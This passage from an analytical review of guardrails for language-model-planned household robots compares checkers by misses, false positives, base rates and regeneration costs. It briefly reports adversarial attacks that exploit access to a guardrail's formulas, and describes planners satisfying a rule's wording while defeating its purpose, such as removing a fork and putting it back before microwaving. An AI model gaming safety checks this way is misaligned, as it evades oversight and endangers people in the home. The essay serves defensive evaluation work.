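| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% | 25.7% |

With 70 commands, these rates correspond to about 3, 9 and 18 failures. The general rules and the automaton were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the formulas. Without the reasoning, the model omitted some formulas and got others wrong.

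Even with the reasoning, RoboGuard's model sometimes missed rules about timing or failed to treat a hammer as a possible weapon. A person writing rules for a workshop could list hammers once, whereas the model has to infer that they are dangerous again for each map and might not do so every time. However, the model may well recognise a dangerous object that wasn't in the workshop when the person wrote the list, which the list would not cover. Generating rules therefore still leaves gaps, but they depend on what the model identifies at the time rather than on what a person foresaw.

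In tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, an automated attacker with access to RoboGuard's generated formulas and map succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, compared with 2.3% for attacks devised without access to RoboGuard. The rate is still low, but the increase is consistent with an attacker being able to search for actions that the formulas do not cover.

### Asking about hazards that have no rule

SafeGate defers when a hazard matches no template, which is one answer to the objection that rule-writers can't foresee everything. If the model reported that the egg could burst, for example, SafeGate would request a template for sealed or pressurised food.

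But because SafeGate looks up templates only for hazards that the model has listed, it can also miss a hazard that its template library covers. As an invented example, suppose 100 commands are unsafe, the library covers 80 of them, and the model lists 70% of hazards whether or not the library covers them. The model lists 56 of the covered hazards and 14 of the others, so 30 unsafe commands get through.

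If the written rules run on every plan, regardless of what the model has listed, and the world model contains all the facts they need, they catch all 80 covered cases. The model's questions catch another 14, which leaves 6 misses. The same library and model give much better coverage when the model can add to the rules but doesn't control whether they apply.

When no template matches a hazard, SafeGate asks the user to write one. A safety engineer in a factory might manage that, but someone who wants a household robot to prepare an egg would have to specify the conditions under which it can do so safely. Under time pressure, people may write whatever lets the robot continue. A manufacturer could collect unmatched hazards from many homes and have its engineers write the templates, but the first household to encounter a hazard would still have to wait for its template.

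### Learning rules from failures

Another reply is to let the rules grow out of mistakes. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one language model to choose a robot's actions and another, the critic, to review complete runs afterwards. The critic looks for actions that failed or wasted time and writes LTL rules against them. An automaton then enforces the rules in later runs. In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent that kept making the same tool might receive the rule:

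G [ has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe ]

That is, if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, its next action must not be to make one.

Every condition in a learned rule must have occurred in a run that the critic reviewed. This prevents the critic from writing rules about imaginary situations and limits the number of rules. Gokhale and colleagues prove that a run of N steps can produce at most N rules of this form if every state is to keep at least one permitted action.

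On 100 simulated household tasks, learned rules raised the number completed from 47 to 72. For instance, the agent discovered that an item had to be in the sink before it could be soaked. The critic reviewed failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the rules blocked a further 15% of actions as unsafe. None of the household rules came from people, which shows that a system can acquire rules nobody thought to write.

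These results concern failures that the simulator reports. If the robot tries to soak a rag in the wrong place, it receives an error message and nothing is damaged. To learn about the egg in the same way, it would have to burst one. If it pours coffee into a cup that held bleach, it detects no failure, so the critic has no error to learn from. Practising in simulation avoids the damage, but someone must first foresee these hazards and build them into the simulator.

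The available predicates also limit which rules the critic can express, and this was the most common cause of failure in the household tasks. For example, there are 24 correct ways for a robot to put four plates into four boxes so that each box has a plate. The critic had only predicates such as "plate 1 is inside box 1", so a rule that allowed all 24 was too complicated to write reliably. A person who noticed the problem could add the predicate "box 1 contains a plate". In the Minecraft tests, people chose the predicates by hand.

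Gokhale and colleagues also remove a rule if it blocks the agent too often, so that a bad rule doesn't leave the agent stuck. This makes sense for a rule about pickaxes, but if the same policy applied to the microwave rule, a planner that kept proposing to heat the fork would eventually get the rule removed. In their general design, experts write the safety rules and the critic writes rules about efficiency, although the experiments relied on learned rules. A designer who combines the two would have to exempt the experts' rules from removal.

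### Withholding hazards from the rule-writers

An experiment could settle much of this dispute by keeping some hazards secret from the people who write the rules. The organisers would need to withhold whole kinds of hazard, such as all those involving pressure, allergies or something left behind after the task. Splitting a benchmark at random isn't enough, because rule-writers who have seen a phone in a bowl of water have already seen the kind of harm involved in a test with a laptop under a tap.

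One group would write the rules and choose the examples for every system, spending the same amount of time on each. Another group would write the test, including a harmless counterpart for every hazard, so that a checker couldn't succeed by refusing everything. All the checkers should receive the same plans and scene descriptions. It would help to run the test twice, once with a complete world model and once with what the robot's cameras supply, because the difference would show how many misses come from perception rather than the rules.

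Withholding hazards from a language model is harder than withholding them from a person, because the model's training data may include the benchmark or a forum post about one of the hazards, such as an exploding egg. This exposure is fair in one respect, since supporters of model-written rules claim broad training data as an advantage. But a model that has memorised the benchmark's answers would seem better than it is, so the test hazards should be new and written after the model's training ended.

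If fixed rules caught few of the withheld hazards while models caught most of them, the result would support the critics of fixed rules. If both did badly, a designer would do better to limit the robot's tasks or make it ask more questions. The organisers could test a system such as LogicGuard by letting it learn in one set of homes, freezing its rules and then moving it to homes with different hazards.

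The test would also have to be much larger than those described above. SafeGate missed none of its 30 scenarios, but even if those had been a random sample of household hazards, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence level, a checker would have to catch every one of about 300 withheld hazards.

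## Correct plans that the checker rejects

A checker that rejected every plan would catch all 300 of those withheld hazards but prevent the robot from doing any work. Coverage therefore means little without a false-positive rate. Researchers disagree about whether coverage can rise without more false positives. Wang and colleagues (not the AgentSpec team), who published a benchmark of robot guardrails in October 2026, call the two goals "inherently coupled" because both depend on how readily a guardrail intervenes. Obi and colleagues report that SafeGate stopped every unsafe command in their own benchmark and still accepted more than 90% of the safe ones.

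A checker usually rejects a plan that breaks even one rule, so adding a rule can add wrongful rejections but can't remove existing ones. If each of 50 rules wrongly rejects one safe plan in a thousand, and the rules err independently, together they reject 4.9% of safe plans.

An engineer can rewrite a rule instead of adding one. A rule against microwaving forks rejects plans to microwave plastic forks but accepts plans to microwave metal spoons. A rule against microwaving metal handles both cases correctly. It covers more hazards and rejects fewer good plans, but the robot needs perception good enough to tell metal from plastic.

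### Why a checker rejects a good plan

Like many rules, the fork rule is deliberately broader than the hazard. A rule-writer has to describe danger through facts the robot can check, such as the name of a place or the type of an object. "Stay out of the construction area" is easy to check, but the danger comes from the machines and the work overhead, and there may be neither on a Sunday. A robot could then fetch a forgotten helmet without doing any harm, but the checker would still reject the plan. The writer could limit the rule to working hours, but then the robot would need to know when people are working.

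A checker can also reject a correct plan when the rule is right but the world model is wrong. For example, if someone takes a fork out of the microwave while the robot is in another room, the robot's record still has the fork inside, and the checker rejects every plan to heat lunch until the robot looks again. If the robot opens the microwave only as part of a plan to heat something, these rejections may keep it from ever looking inside and correcting the record. The rule that Wu and colleagues added for objects of unknown material also rejects correct plans, such as heating a ceramic bowl whose material nobody recorded.

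Mistranslated rules do their damage more quietly. A parent says, "Don't go into the bedroom until the baby is awake." In LTL this should be:

¬in(bedroom) U awake(baby)

If the translation model writes G ¬in(bedroom) instead, the formula bans the robot from the bedroom permanently. Nobody notices the error during the nap, when both formulas keep the robot out, but in the afternoon it prevents the robot from collecting the laundry. Such mistakes may be one reason agents in the safety chip experiments completed fewer tasks when no expert had checked the formulas.

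The last cause of false rejections is that a valid plan can take a form the rule-writer didn't expect. Suppose a rule requires the robot to take out the fork before turning on the microwave, and the checker searches the log for that action. If the robot takes out the plate with the fork on it, the microwave contains no metal, but the log doesn't show the required action, so the checker rejects turning on the microwave. The rule about the state of the kitchen would accept it.

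The studies that follow count false positives without sorting them by cause, which makes it hard to know what to fix. A log of rejections would help, because a wrong map should cause false positives in one building across many rules, while a rule that is too broad should cause them wherever the same action comes up.

### SafeGate on 230 commands

The benchmark by Obi and colleagues consists of commands for robots that handle objects, drive around or assist people. The simplest take fewer than five actions and the most complex more than 11. Of the commands, 83 are safe and 100 are unsafe, and the rest are ambiguous. (The published percentages fit 46 ambiguous commands, which makes 229 in total instead of the advertised 230.)

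SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues also gave the same commands and scene descriptions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told the models to accept, reject or defer.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Safe commands stopped (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Share of stopped commands that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 6 | 0 | 94.3% |
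| SELP | 85.5% | 12 | 26 | 86.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 21 | 39 | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51.8% | 40 | 0 | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 12.0% | 73 | 0 | 57.8% |

The last column excludes ambiguous commands. Among the first three systems, the one that accepted the most safe commands also accepted the fewest unsafe ones, so there was no trade-off. The two judges without SafeGate's structure matched its detection of unsafe commands by also stopping a great many harmless ones.

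"Stopped" includes deferrals, in which the system asks for more information. All 40 of GPT-4o's false positives were deferrals, including some for routine requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf. SafeGate deferred four safe commands and rejected two outright. The table counts deferrals and rejections as the same error. Most people would probably prefer SafeGate's six errors to 40 needless questions, but a hospital might not.

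The same team wrote SafeGate's first hazard templates and the benchmark's tasks, which may have improved SafeGate's results in both columns, including false positives. SafeGate defers whenever its model lists a hazard that has no template. If another team had written the safe commands, more of them might have involved minor hazards without templates, and each of those would have been a false positive.

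SELP and RoboGuard were built to check plans, but this test covered only the stages before planning, so they had to apply their constraints to the command. Obi and colleagues write that SELP assumes the command is safe. RoboGuard allowed every safe task in its own tests, where it had plans to inspect. The table is fair evidence that a plan checker makes a poor command filter, but weak evidence about how many good plans either system would reject.

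The figures are also imprecise because there were only 83 safe commands. SafeGate's false-positive rate was 7.2%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. Its lead over RoboGuard and GPT-4o on safe commands is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over SELP could be (p = 0.109). The test statistic implies that SafeGate and SELP disagreed on 14 safe commands, of which SafeGate accepted ten and SELP four.

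### Rejections when most plans are safe

More than half of the clearly labelled commands in that benchmark were unsafe. A household robot receives mostly harmless commands, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the checker's rejections would be false positives.

Take 10,000 plans, of which 1 in 100 is unsafe. A checker catches all the unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 7.2% of the safe ones, which was SafeGate's rate:

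- unsafe plans rejected: 100
- safe plans rejected: 0.072 × 9,900 ≈ 713
- share of rejections that are justified: 100 / 813 ≈ 12%

In general, if p is the share of plans that are unsafe, d the share of those that the checker catches and f its false-positive rate, the justified share is:

p·d / [ p·d + (1 − p)·f ]

With the same checker, 61% of rejections are justified if 1 plan in 10 is unsafe, and 1.4% are if 1 in 1,000 is. Better detection can't raise these figures, because the checker already catches every unsafe plan. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the rejections to be justified when 1 plan in 100 is unsafe.

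Seven needless rejections for each unsafe plan caught may be acceptable if the unsafe plan would have started a fire, but not if it would only have stained a tablecloth. A broad rule about microwaves and metal is therefore easier to justify than a broad rule about spills. The calculation also depends on every rejection being equally convincing to the person who receives it. An owner who can override the checker, and who has found it wrong seven times out of eight, may start approving plans without reading the warning, which would let through some of the hazards the checker detected.

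### A thousand trials without a false rejection

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports no false positives. In its framework, the model asks to use a skill, such as grasping an object, and separate software checks the request against the permissions and risk level listed for that skill and the rules for the current environment. The software can also modify a request instead of rejecting it, for example by lowering the force of a grasp when people are nearby.

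Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. The software blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 authorised ones. The researchers attribute the lack of false rejections to the simulation, in which authorised and unauthorised requests were easy to tell apart, and they expect false rejections in real use.

Their comparison systems support that explanation. All five also had no false rejections, including one that made no checks. Another repeated the check with force and speed limits 10–15% tighter but blocked no more requests of either kind than the others with the same rules. Tighter limits normally block a few requests just inside the old ones, so no request seems to have come near the limits.

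The zero was also likely because the trials counted a request as authorised if it complied with the policy, which is what the software checked. If the policy had banned the robot from a safe corridor, the trials would have recorded each rejection there as correct. They could therefore reveal mistakes in applying the rules, but not rules that were too broad. Qin and colleagues do name badly specified policies as a cause of over-blocking.

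Their framework also monitors actions that are already under way, with a sensitivity setting that is lower in some environments to avoid false alarms. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations detected from 0% to 96.4%. They present this as a trade-off, but they counted only the violations detected, the unsafe actions that continued and the recoveries, not the false alarms. Based on those counts alone, a sensitivity of 1 would be the best choice in every environment. To find out how many false alarms that would cause, somebody would have to repeat the test with harmless actions and count the interruptions.

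### Six guardrails on the same safe tasks

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They attached six guardrails, one at a time, to the same household robot, simulated in AI2-THOR, and gave it 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench. GPT-4o planned each task as a sequence of low-level actions chosen from 17 skills.

The six guardrails included AgentSpec, RoboGuard and RoboSafe. Two others, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, were trained classifiers. The first is a general safety model from Meta, and the second is meant for robots. The last guardrail, MADRA, has several language-model agents debate whether a command is safe. The team counted any safe task that a guardrail interrupted as a false positive. To decide whether the robot had completed a task, they compared the objects' final states with a list or, if there was no list, asked GPT-4o to judge the robot's actions.

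| Guardrail | False positives | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec, checking each action | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan and a camera image | 11.71% | 57.86% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan and a camera image | 19.40% | 50.50% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan only | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| RoboSafe, checking each action | 91.00% | 11.33% |

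AgentSpec interrupted about ten safe tasks, and the robot completed about three fewer tasks than it did without a guardrail. Some of the interrupted tasks would presumably have failed anyway. The planner's own mistakes caused far more failures than AgentSpec's did, since more than a third of the tasks failed with no guardrail.

Three teams have measured how often AgentSpec stops a robot from completing safe tasks it could otherwise do, with similar results. The share was about 7% in AgentSpec's own tests, 5% in those reported in *RoboSafe* and 2% here.

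For every guardrail except RoboSafe, multiplying 64.77% by the share of tasks that the guardrail did not interrupt gives a figure within 2.5 percentage points of the measured completion rate. RoboSafe did not interrupt 27 tasks, but the robot completed 34, so it must have finished at least seven after an interruption. That fits RoboSafe's design, since RoboSafe can insert a corrective step and return to the plan.

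On the benchmark's unsafe tasks, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 7.24% of cases on average, compared with 80.47% for AgentSpec and 40.00% for Llama Guard when it checked only the wording of the command.

RoboSafe is stricter than AgentSpec, but it barely distinguished unsafe tasks from safe ones. With GPT-4o as the planner, it intervened in about 93% of the unsafe tasks and 91% of the safe ones. A guardrail that stopped 92% of tasks at random would have done almost as well. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboSafe intervened in about 77% of the unsafe tasks and 75% of the safe ones. Its low miss rate in this test is therefore little evidence that it can recognise danger.

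Llama Guard's command check is a better test of whether reducing misses must increase false positives. Its false-positive rate was 2.68%, slightly below AgentSpec's, and it had about half as many misses. The same classifier did worse on both measures when it checked the plan instead of the command. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a low-level plan look riskier out of context. For example, a classifier may flag "pick up the knife" even when it is an ordinary step in making a sandwich.

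The benchmark probably overstates how well command checks work, because many of its unsafe instructions describe the harm quite openly, unlike "heat my lunch". Still, the result shows that a designer can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once by checking at a different point.

Both classifiers had fewer false positives but more misses when they received a camera image as well as text, and this happened with both planners. The image made the classifiers more lenient instead of reducing both kinds of error, although it should help them distinguish a metal bowl from a ceramic one. Wang and colleagues think this may be because most of what the camera captures in a home is harmless. In the HomeGuard experiments, boxes around the relevant objects helped a model recognise hazards, which suggests that the useful information is in the image but the classifiers don't pick it out.

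### RoboSafe at 89% and at 11%

In its own tests, *RoboSafe* reduced agents' success rate on safe tasks from 96.22% without a guardrail to 89.00%. AgentSpec reduced it to 91.22%, and ThinkSafe to 24.11%.

The October benchmark tested the same system. Wang and colleagues cite the title, lead author and workshop of Le Wang's April 2026 talk on *RoboSafe* at the ICLR machine-learning conference. Both evaluations used the AI2-THOR simulator and SafeAgentBench's detailed safe instructions, so the choice of tasks can't explain much of the difference.

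RoboSafe measures success as the share of plans that the agent managed to execute, while the benchmark required the robot to reach the goal. This difference may partly explain why the unguarded agents scored 96.22% in the first evaluation and 64.77% in the second. It can't explain why RoboSafe's effect differed so much, though. With RoboSafe, the success rate was 92% of the unguarded rate in the first evaluation and 17% in the second.

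There were several differences in how the two teams set the system up:

| | RoboSafe's own tests | October benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | three agents that respond to feedback from the simulator | a model that writes the action sequence directly |
| Planning model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Model that writes the conditions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | not named |
| Input to the guardrail | text and camera images | text only |
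| Initial memory | eight examples from SafeAgentBench | not described |

The planning model probably isn't the main cause, because RoboSafe interrupted most safe tasks with either model. The way the agent plans may matter more. An agent that responds to feedback can try another action after a mistaken block and still finish the task. If it does, the mistake doesn't lower its success rate. RoboSafe's own results don't include a count of false positives, so there could be many despite its 89.00% success rate.

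The missing images and the unnamed model seem at least as important. Without images showing what the objects are, a model could easily write conditions that block anything it is unsure about. RoboSafe tested different models in the guardrail, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best results on both safe and unsafe tasks, so a different model might do worse on both.

Besides the eight examples, RoboSafe had another advantage in its own tests. Its scoring formula gives the action a weight of 0.6 when searching memory, and the team chose that value because it gave the highest success on safe tasks. If the October version started with less suitable examples, mistaken conditions that it added to its memory may have worsened its results further.

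None of this is certain, but it would be easy to test. Somebody could rerun the October benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then add the camera images, then the eight examples, and see at which step the false positives drop. A log of which condition stopped the robot in each of the 273 interrupted tasks might also show that a few bad conditions caused most of the interruptions.

RoboGuard's results vary as well. It rejected no safe tasks in its own tests, interrupted 3.34% of safe tasks in the October benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2, and stopped 25.3% of safe commands in the SafeGate benchmark, where it had no plans to check. These rates depend on the test as much as on the guardrail, so no single one can be taken as RoboGuard's false-positive rate.

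### Small errors over a long task

RoboSafe's 91.00% also becomes less surprising when one considers that it checks every action. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a share q of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a task of n steps runs without a false stop with probability:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the checker wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, the chance that a 50-step task runs without a false stop is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Nearly four in ten of these tasks would therefore be wrongly stopped at least once. For 95% of them to run without a false stop, the checker could wrongly block only about one harmless step in a thousand.

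The formula also gives the per-step false-positive rate from the share of safe tasks interrupted. If the tasks in the October benchmark took ten steps each, RoboSafe's 91% would correspond to wrongly blocking about 21% of harmless steps. AgentSpec's 3.36% would correspond to about 0.34% of steps, and at that rate it would interrupt 16% of safe 50-step tasks. A false-positive rate from a benchmark of short tasks can therefore greatly underestimate how often a checker would interrupt a robot that spends an hour tidying a house.

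Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the world model lists a ceramic bowl as metal, the checker will reject every plan to heat soup in it, but the mistake won't affect a plan to sweep the floor. When errors cluster like this, more tasks run without a false stop than the formula predicts. But generating new plans doesn't correct the record, so the checker will keep rejecting any that heat soup in that bowl.

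## What repeated regeneration costs and what it lets through

If the planner names a bowl that isn't in the kitchen, a second attempt may be enough. A new plan won't help if the world model wrongly lists a ceramic bowl as metal. A system that regenerates after every rejection treats both cases the same way. It could also stop, correct the output or ask a person, and the best choice depends on what caused the rejection.

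Regeneration is the easiest of these to build, since it needs only a loop around a model that the robot already has.

### How many attempts a plan needs

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts an output, and suppose for now that it is the same for every attempt. The system makes a second attempt only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − a, and a third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − a)². With a cap of K attempts, the expected number of attempts is

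1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(K−1) = [1 − (1 − a)^K] / a

All K attempts fail with probability (1 − a)^K. Without a cap, the average number of attempts is 1/a.

*RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025) reports some acceptance rates. The system builds on RoboEarth, a European project from the early 2010s that let robots share structured task descriptions called "action recipes". Engineers used to write these by hand, but a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama now generates them. The robot's control program queries each recipe in Prolog, a logic programming language, to find the next action, the object and its location. If the recipe names an object missing from the robot's record of the home, or uses a term that RoboEarth doesn't define, the query typically fails or returns nothing. The system then flags the recipe as unusable and prompts the model again.

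Bozcuoğlu and Liu ran four commands 100 times each and counted the usable recipes. The other columns of this table apply the formulas to their counts, with a cap of three attempts:

| Command | Usable recipes in 100 trials | Average attempts | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive the objects on the dining table | 97 | 1.03 | 0.003% |
| Serve me a drink | 88 | 1.13 | 0.17% |
| Serve me the red small fruit | 76 | 1.30 | 1.4% |
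| Clean the dining table | 73 | 1.34 | 2.0% |

On these figures, even the worst command needs only about a third more model calls than it would without retries, and a cap of five attempts would reduce its failure rate to 0.14%.

But "usable" means only that the queries succeeded. In the example recipe for cleaning the dining table, the robot takes every object registered on the table to the trash, and the example given of such an object is a mug. The mug and the trash both exist, so the recipe passes and nothing triggers regeneration.

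### Why the next attempt often fails too

The formula works fairly well when the model answers one command repeatedly, but badly when a is an average over tasks of different difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. The language model Llama 3 8B solves problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Calculating from each problem's own solution rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

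The same thing could happen in a home. Suppose the checker accepts 97% of the plans for three quarters of the tasks but only 1% for the rest, perhaps because the world model is wrong about a bowl or a door. The average acceptance rate would be 73%, the same as for cleaning the dining table.

| | All tasks equally hard | A quarter nearly impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first attempt passes | 73% | 73% |
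| Chance that the second passes, if the first failed | 73% | 9% |
| Tasks with no plan after 3 attempts | 2.0% | 24.3% |
| Tasks with no plan after 10 attempts | 0.0002% | 22.6% |
| Average attempts, cap of 3 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| Average attempts, cap of 10 | 1.37 | 3.16 |

In the mixed home, raising the cap from three to ten doubles the number of model calls and rescues fewer than two tasks in a hundred. About 92% of the tasks that fail once are nearly impossible, so the first rejection already provides most of the evidence that retrying won't help. A designer can tell which column a robot is in by logging how often second attempts succeed.

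Worse still, a faulty rule can block every correct plan. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat wrongly rejected answers as a lesser problem, because the system can keep generating until a correct answer passes. They concede that a checker might reject every correct answer, but find it unclear whether this happens in practice. It is easy to imagine with robots. For instance, the mistranslated rule that permanently bans the robot from the bedroom rejects every correct plan to fetch the laundry from there.

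If a rule forbids every correct plan, only wrong plans can pass, however many times the planner tries. Suppose the planner writes a correct plan 80% of the time and the checker misses 30% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of outputs, such as a plan to wash the clean towels the robot might find in the bathroom. Regeneration gives the planner more chances to produce a wrong plan that the rule allows, so the chance that the robot executes one rises from 6% with a single attempt to 17% with up to three and 46% with up to ten.

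### More attempts, more errors

Retries also pass more errors when the rules are sound. Keep the planner that is right 80% of the time and the checker that misses 30% of wrong outputs, but let the checker reject only 5% of correct ones. On a single attempt:

- a correct plan passes: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%
- a wrong plan passes: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%
- the checker rejects the plan: 18%

If the system keeps trying until something passes, the 18% divides in the same proportion, 76 to 6. In the end the robot executes a correct plan in 76/82 = 92.7% of tasks and a wrong one in 7.3%. Iyengar's formula gives the stages in between. If g is the probability that an output is both correct and accepted, the chance of executing a correct output within N attempts is

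(g / a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

Here g is 0.76 and a is 0.82, so the ceiling g/a is 92.7%. More attempts cannot raise it. A designer who wants a higher ceiling has to improve the planner or the checker.

This calculation again assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the planner is always right on three quarters of the tasks and right only 20% of the time on the rest. It is still right 80% of the time on average, and the checker has the same error rates as before. The first attempt gives exactly the same result, but later attempts don't:

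| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: correct | Equal tasks: wrong | Mixed tasks: correct | Mixed tasks: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 6.0% | 76.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 7.1% | 82.3% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 7.3% | 84.0% | 11.4% |
| Unlimited | 92.7% | 7.3% | 86.0% | 14.0% |

When tasks vary in difficulty, unlimited retries more than double the share of wrong plans that the robot executes. Nearly all the easy tasks pass within an attempt or two, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, which the planner usually gets wrong. The second attempt adds 6.3 percentage points of correct plans and 3.4 of wrong ones. The third adds 1.7 points of correct plans and 1.9 of wrong ones, and from then on another attempt is more likely to add a wrong plan than a correct one.

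Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with code. (Their "false positive", a wrong program that passes the tests, is called a miss here.) Language models wrote 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. The original tests never rejected a correct program, so the checker's only errors were misses. The share of accepted programs that were wrong still rose with the number of attempts, sharply for some models and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, most of which were either very easy or very hard for a given model.

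They then assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed the check. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though they counted computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the outputs are, although robots differ from programs in many ways and these models are old. In the table with mixed tasks, the best number of attempts is two with a penalty of 1 and one with a penalty of 2. A robot that tidies books could therefore reasonably have a higher cap on attempts than one that handles bleach, even if both use the same planner and checker.

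### Strict rules and second chances

The strongest argument for regeneration is that it makes false positives less harmful. In the example with equal tasks, the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct plans. If the robot has one attempt, it loses four correct plans in every hundred tasks. With unlimited attempts, eliminating these rejections would raise the share of correct plans only from 92.7% to 93.0%, while halving the miss rate would raise it to 96.2%.

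A designer who allows retries can use stricter rules. Suppose a stricter checker rejects 20% of correct plans and misses 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the robot executes a correct plan in 64% of tasks and a wrong one in 2%, and does nothing in the remaining 34%. With unlimited attempts, it executes a correct plan in 97% of tasks and a wrong one in 3%, averaging 1.5 attempts per task compared with 1.2 for the less strict checker.

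Iyengar found the same interaction on a benchmark of software repairs, where a language model scored each proposed repair. When the agent had a single attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker discarded correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing such settings used no checker when the agent had one attempt, a lenient checker when it had two and a stricter one when it had four or more. A robot needs its checker even on the first attempt, because a bad plan may start a fire, while a bad repair in the benchmark does no harm. But its designers should still choose the strictness of the rules and the cap on retries together.

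All of this holds only for false positives that vary from one attempt to the next. Regeneration can help when a vocabulary check rejects "bucket" because the scene lists a "pail", since the model may well write "pail" next time, but it is a poor fit for the ceramic bowl, where the false positive doesn't vary between attempts.

### Telling the model what was wrong

The formulas assume each attempt is independent of the last, but many systems tell the planner why its plan was rejected, which should improve the next attempt. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues tested such a loop on household tasks in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*. One language model, the judge, marks steps to remove or add and explains each change. Another model then revises the plan. The loop ends when the judge marks no more changes, or after five rounds.

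| Round | Plans with no objections left | If every round had the first round's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 89% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The plans converged in about 1.5 rounds on average, slightly faster than independent attempts would have. Unlike the mathematics problems, they showed no sign of a group that never passed. We would expect both results if the explanations help.

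It is also what one would expect if the planner simply does whatever the judge wants. Convergence means that the judge has stopped objecting, which is a different thing from the plan being right. People had labelled the faulty steps among 1,408 actions, and the various pairs of judge and planner identified between 62% and 90% of them. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the figure was 68% before the loop and between 62% and 68% with it, so further rounds did nothing for the faults that this judge overlooked. Hariharan and colleagues also tried a rule-based check, which found only 22% of the faulty steps. A loop around that check would probably end sooner and leave far more errors in the plans. (Most of these errors were pointless or missing steps, such as picking up a potato to make coffee, and few would have hurt anyone.)

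Explanations help more clearly when a planner would otherwise repeat a dangerous step. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) used a guard agent, a separate language model that checks another agent at each stage of its work. The main agent had 15 household actions, such as "put" and "pour", and each task combined something harmless with something dangerous, such as putting a book on a table and pouring water on a television. After dealing with a danger, the guard agent told the main agent not to try the same thing again. In attacks on the planning stage, this guidance cut the average number of guard calls per task from 40.9 to 12.1 and recoveries from 7.8 to 1.0. It made little difference in the other five kinds of risk, because the agent rarely repeated itself anyway.

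The October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains some indirect evidence that regeneration prevents harm. With GPT-4o as the planner, attackers' commands led to harm in 47.74% of episodes without a guardrail and in 23.85% with RoboGuard, which sends rejected plans back to the planner. Yet the benchmark recorded an intervention by RoboGuard in only about 18% of episodes, so even if every intervention had prevented harm, the rate should have fallen only to about 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the regenerated plans. That would fit the figures if the count of interventions left out plans that RoboGuard rejected once and accepted after revision. In that case, the benchmark's low false-positive rate for RoboGuard may also leave out safe plans that it sent back once.

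They warn, however, that replanning "may still converge to an unsafe plan". Feedback identifies the condition a plan must satisfy, but the easiest way to satisfy it may not serve its purpose. If the feedback is that the fork must come out before the microwave goes on, the planner can take the fork out and put it back before starting the microwave, which the rule about the order of actions allows. Feedback may therefore raise the miss rate as well as the acceptance rate, and a study that reports only how many plans eventually pass can't distinguish the two.

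### What the timings measure

Each further attempt costs at least one call to the planner and one check. Wang and colleagues timed the checks on safe tasks, without counting the planner or the simulator, and also compared the length of whole episodes with and without each guardrail:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's own time per episode | Whole episode compared with no guardrail, GPT-4o | Same, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
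|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s | 1.03 | slightly above 1 |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 15.05 |
| MADRA | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 4.70 |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 20.40 |

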